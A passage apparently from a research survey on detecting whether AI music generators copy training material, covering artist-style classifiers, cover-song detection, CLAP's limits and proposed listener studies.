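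Style was the hardest to detect. In *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a small classifier correctly identified the artist from 100 candidates for 44.9% of original recordings and 10.9% of songs that a generator had made from lyrics, compared with 1% for guessing. Among artists of a single genre, it was right 12.8% to 20.8% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, so part of what it recognised was probably the genre. The generated songs may also contain little of the artist's style, in which case a better detector wouldn't help much.

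The properties predict this order, but the result for cover versions counts against one of them. A melody unfolds over many seconds and no single moment identifies it, yet version models find most covers. This result and the Fotor styles suggest that local cues matter less than how much a target varies compared with its lookalikes.

A company that searches for copying with one method and finds nothing may still have missed other kinds of copying. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) lists six music generators whose makers searched for copied training material, and notes that their methods detect different kinds. Some researchers measure musical similarity with CLAP, a network that relates audio to text. In Araz and colleagues' tests, CLAP identified 84.5% of unchanged clips but scored only 0.02 on finding versions, so a search based on it could easily miss a generated cover. *On the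 Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) describes MiRA, a framework that combines four measures, one of them designed for cover songs.

These studies don't test whether context or agreement on labels matters in music, because their labels come from catalogues that record who performed what. To test agreement, researchers would need to ask several listeners whether a generated song imitates a particular musician. They could then test the effect of context by showing the same listeners the prompt and asking again.
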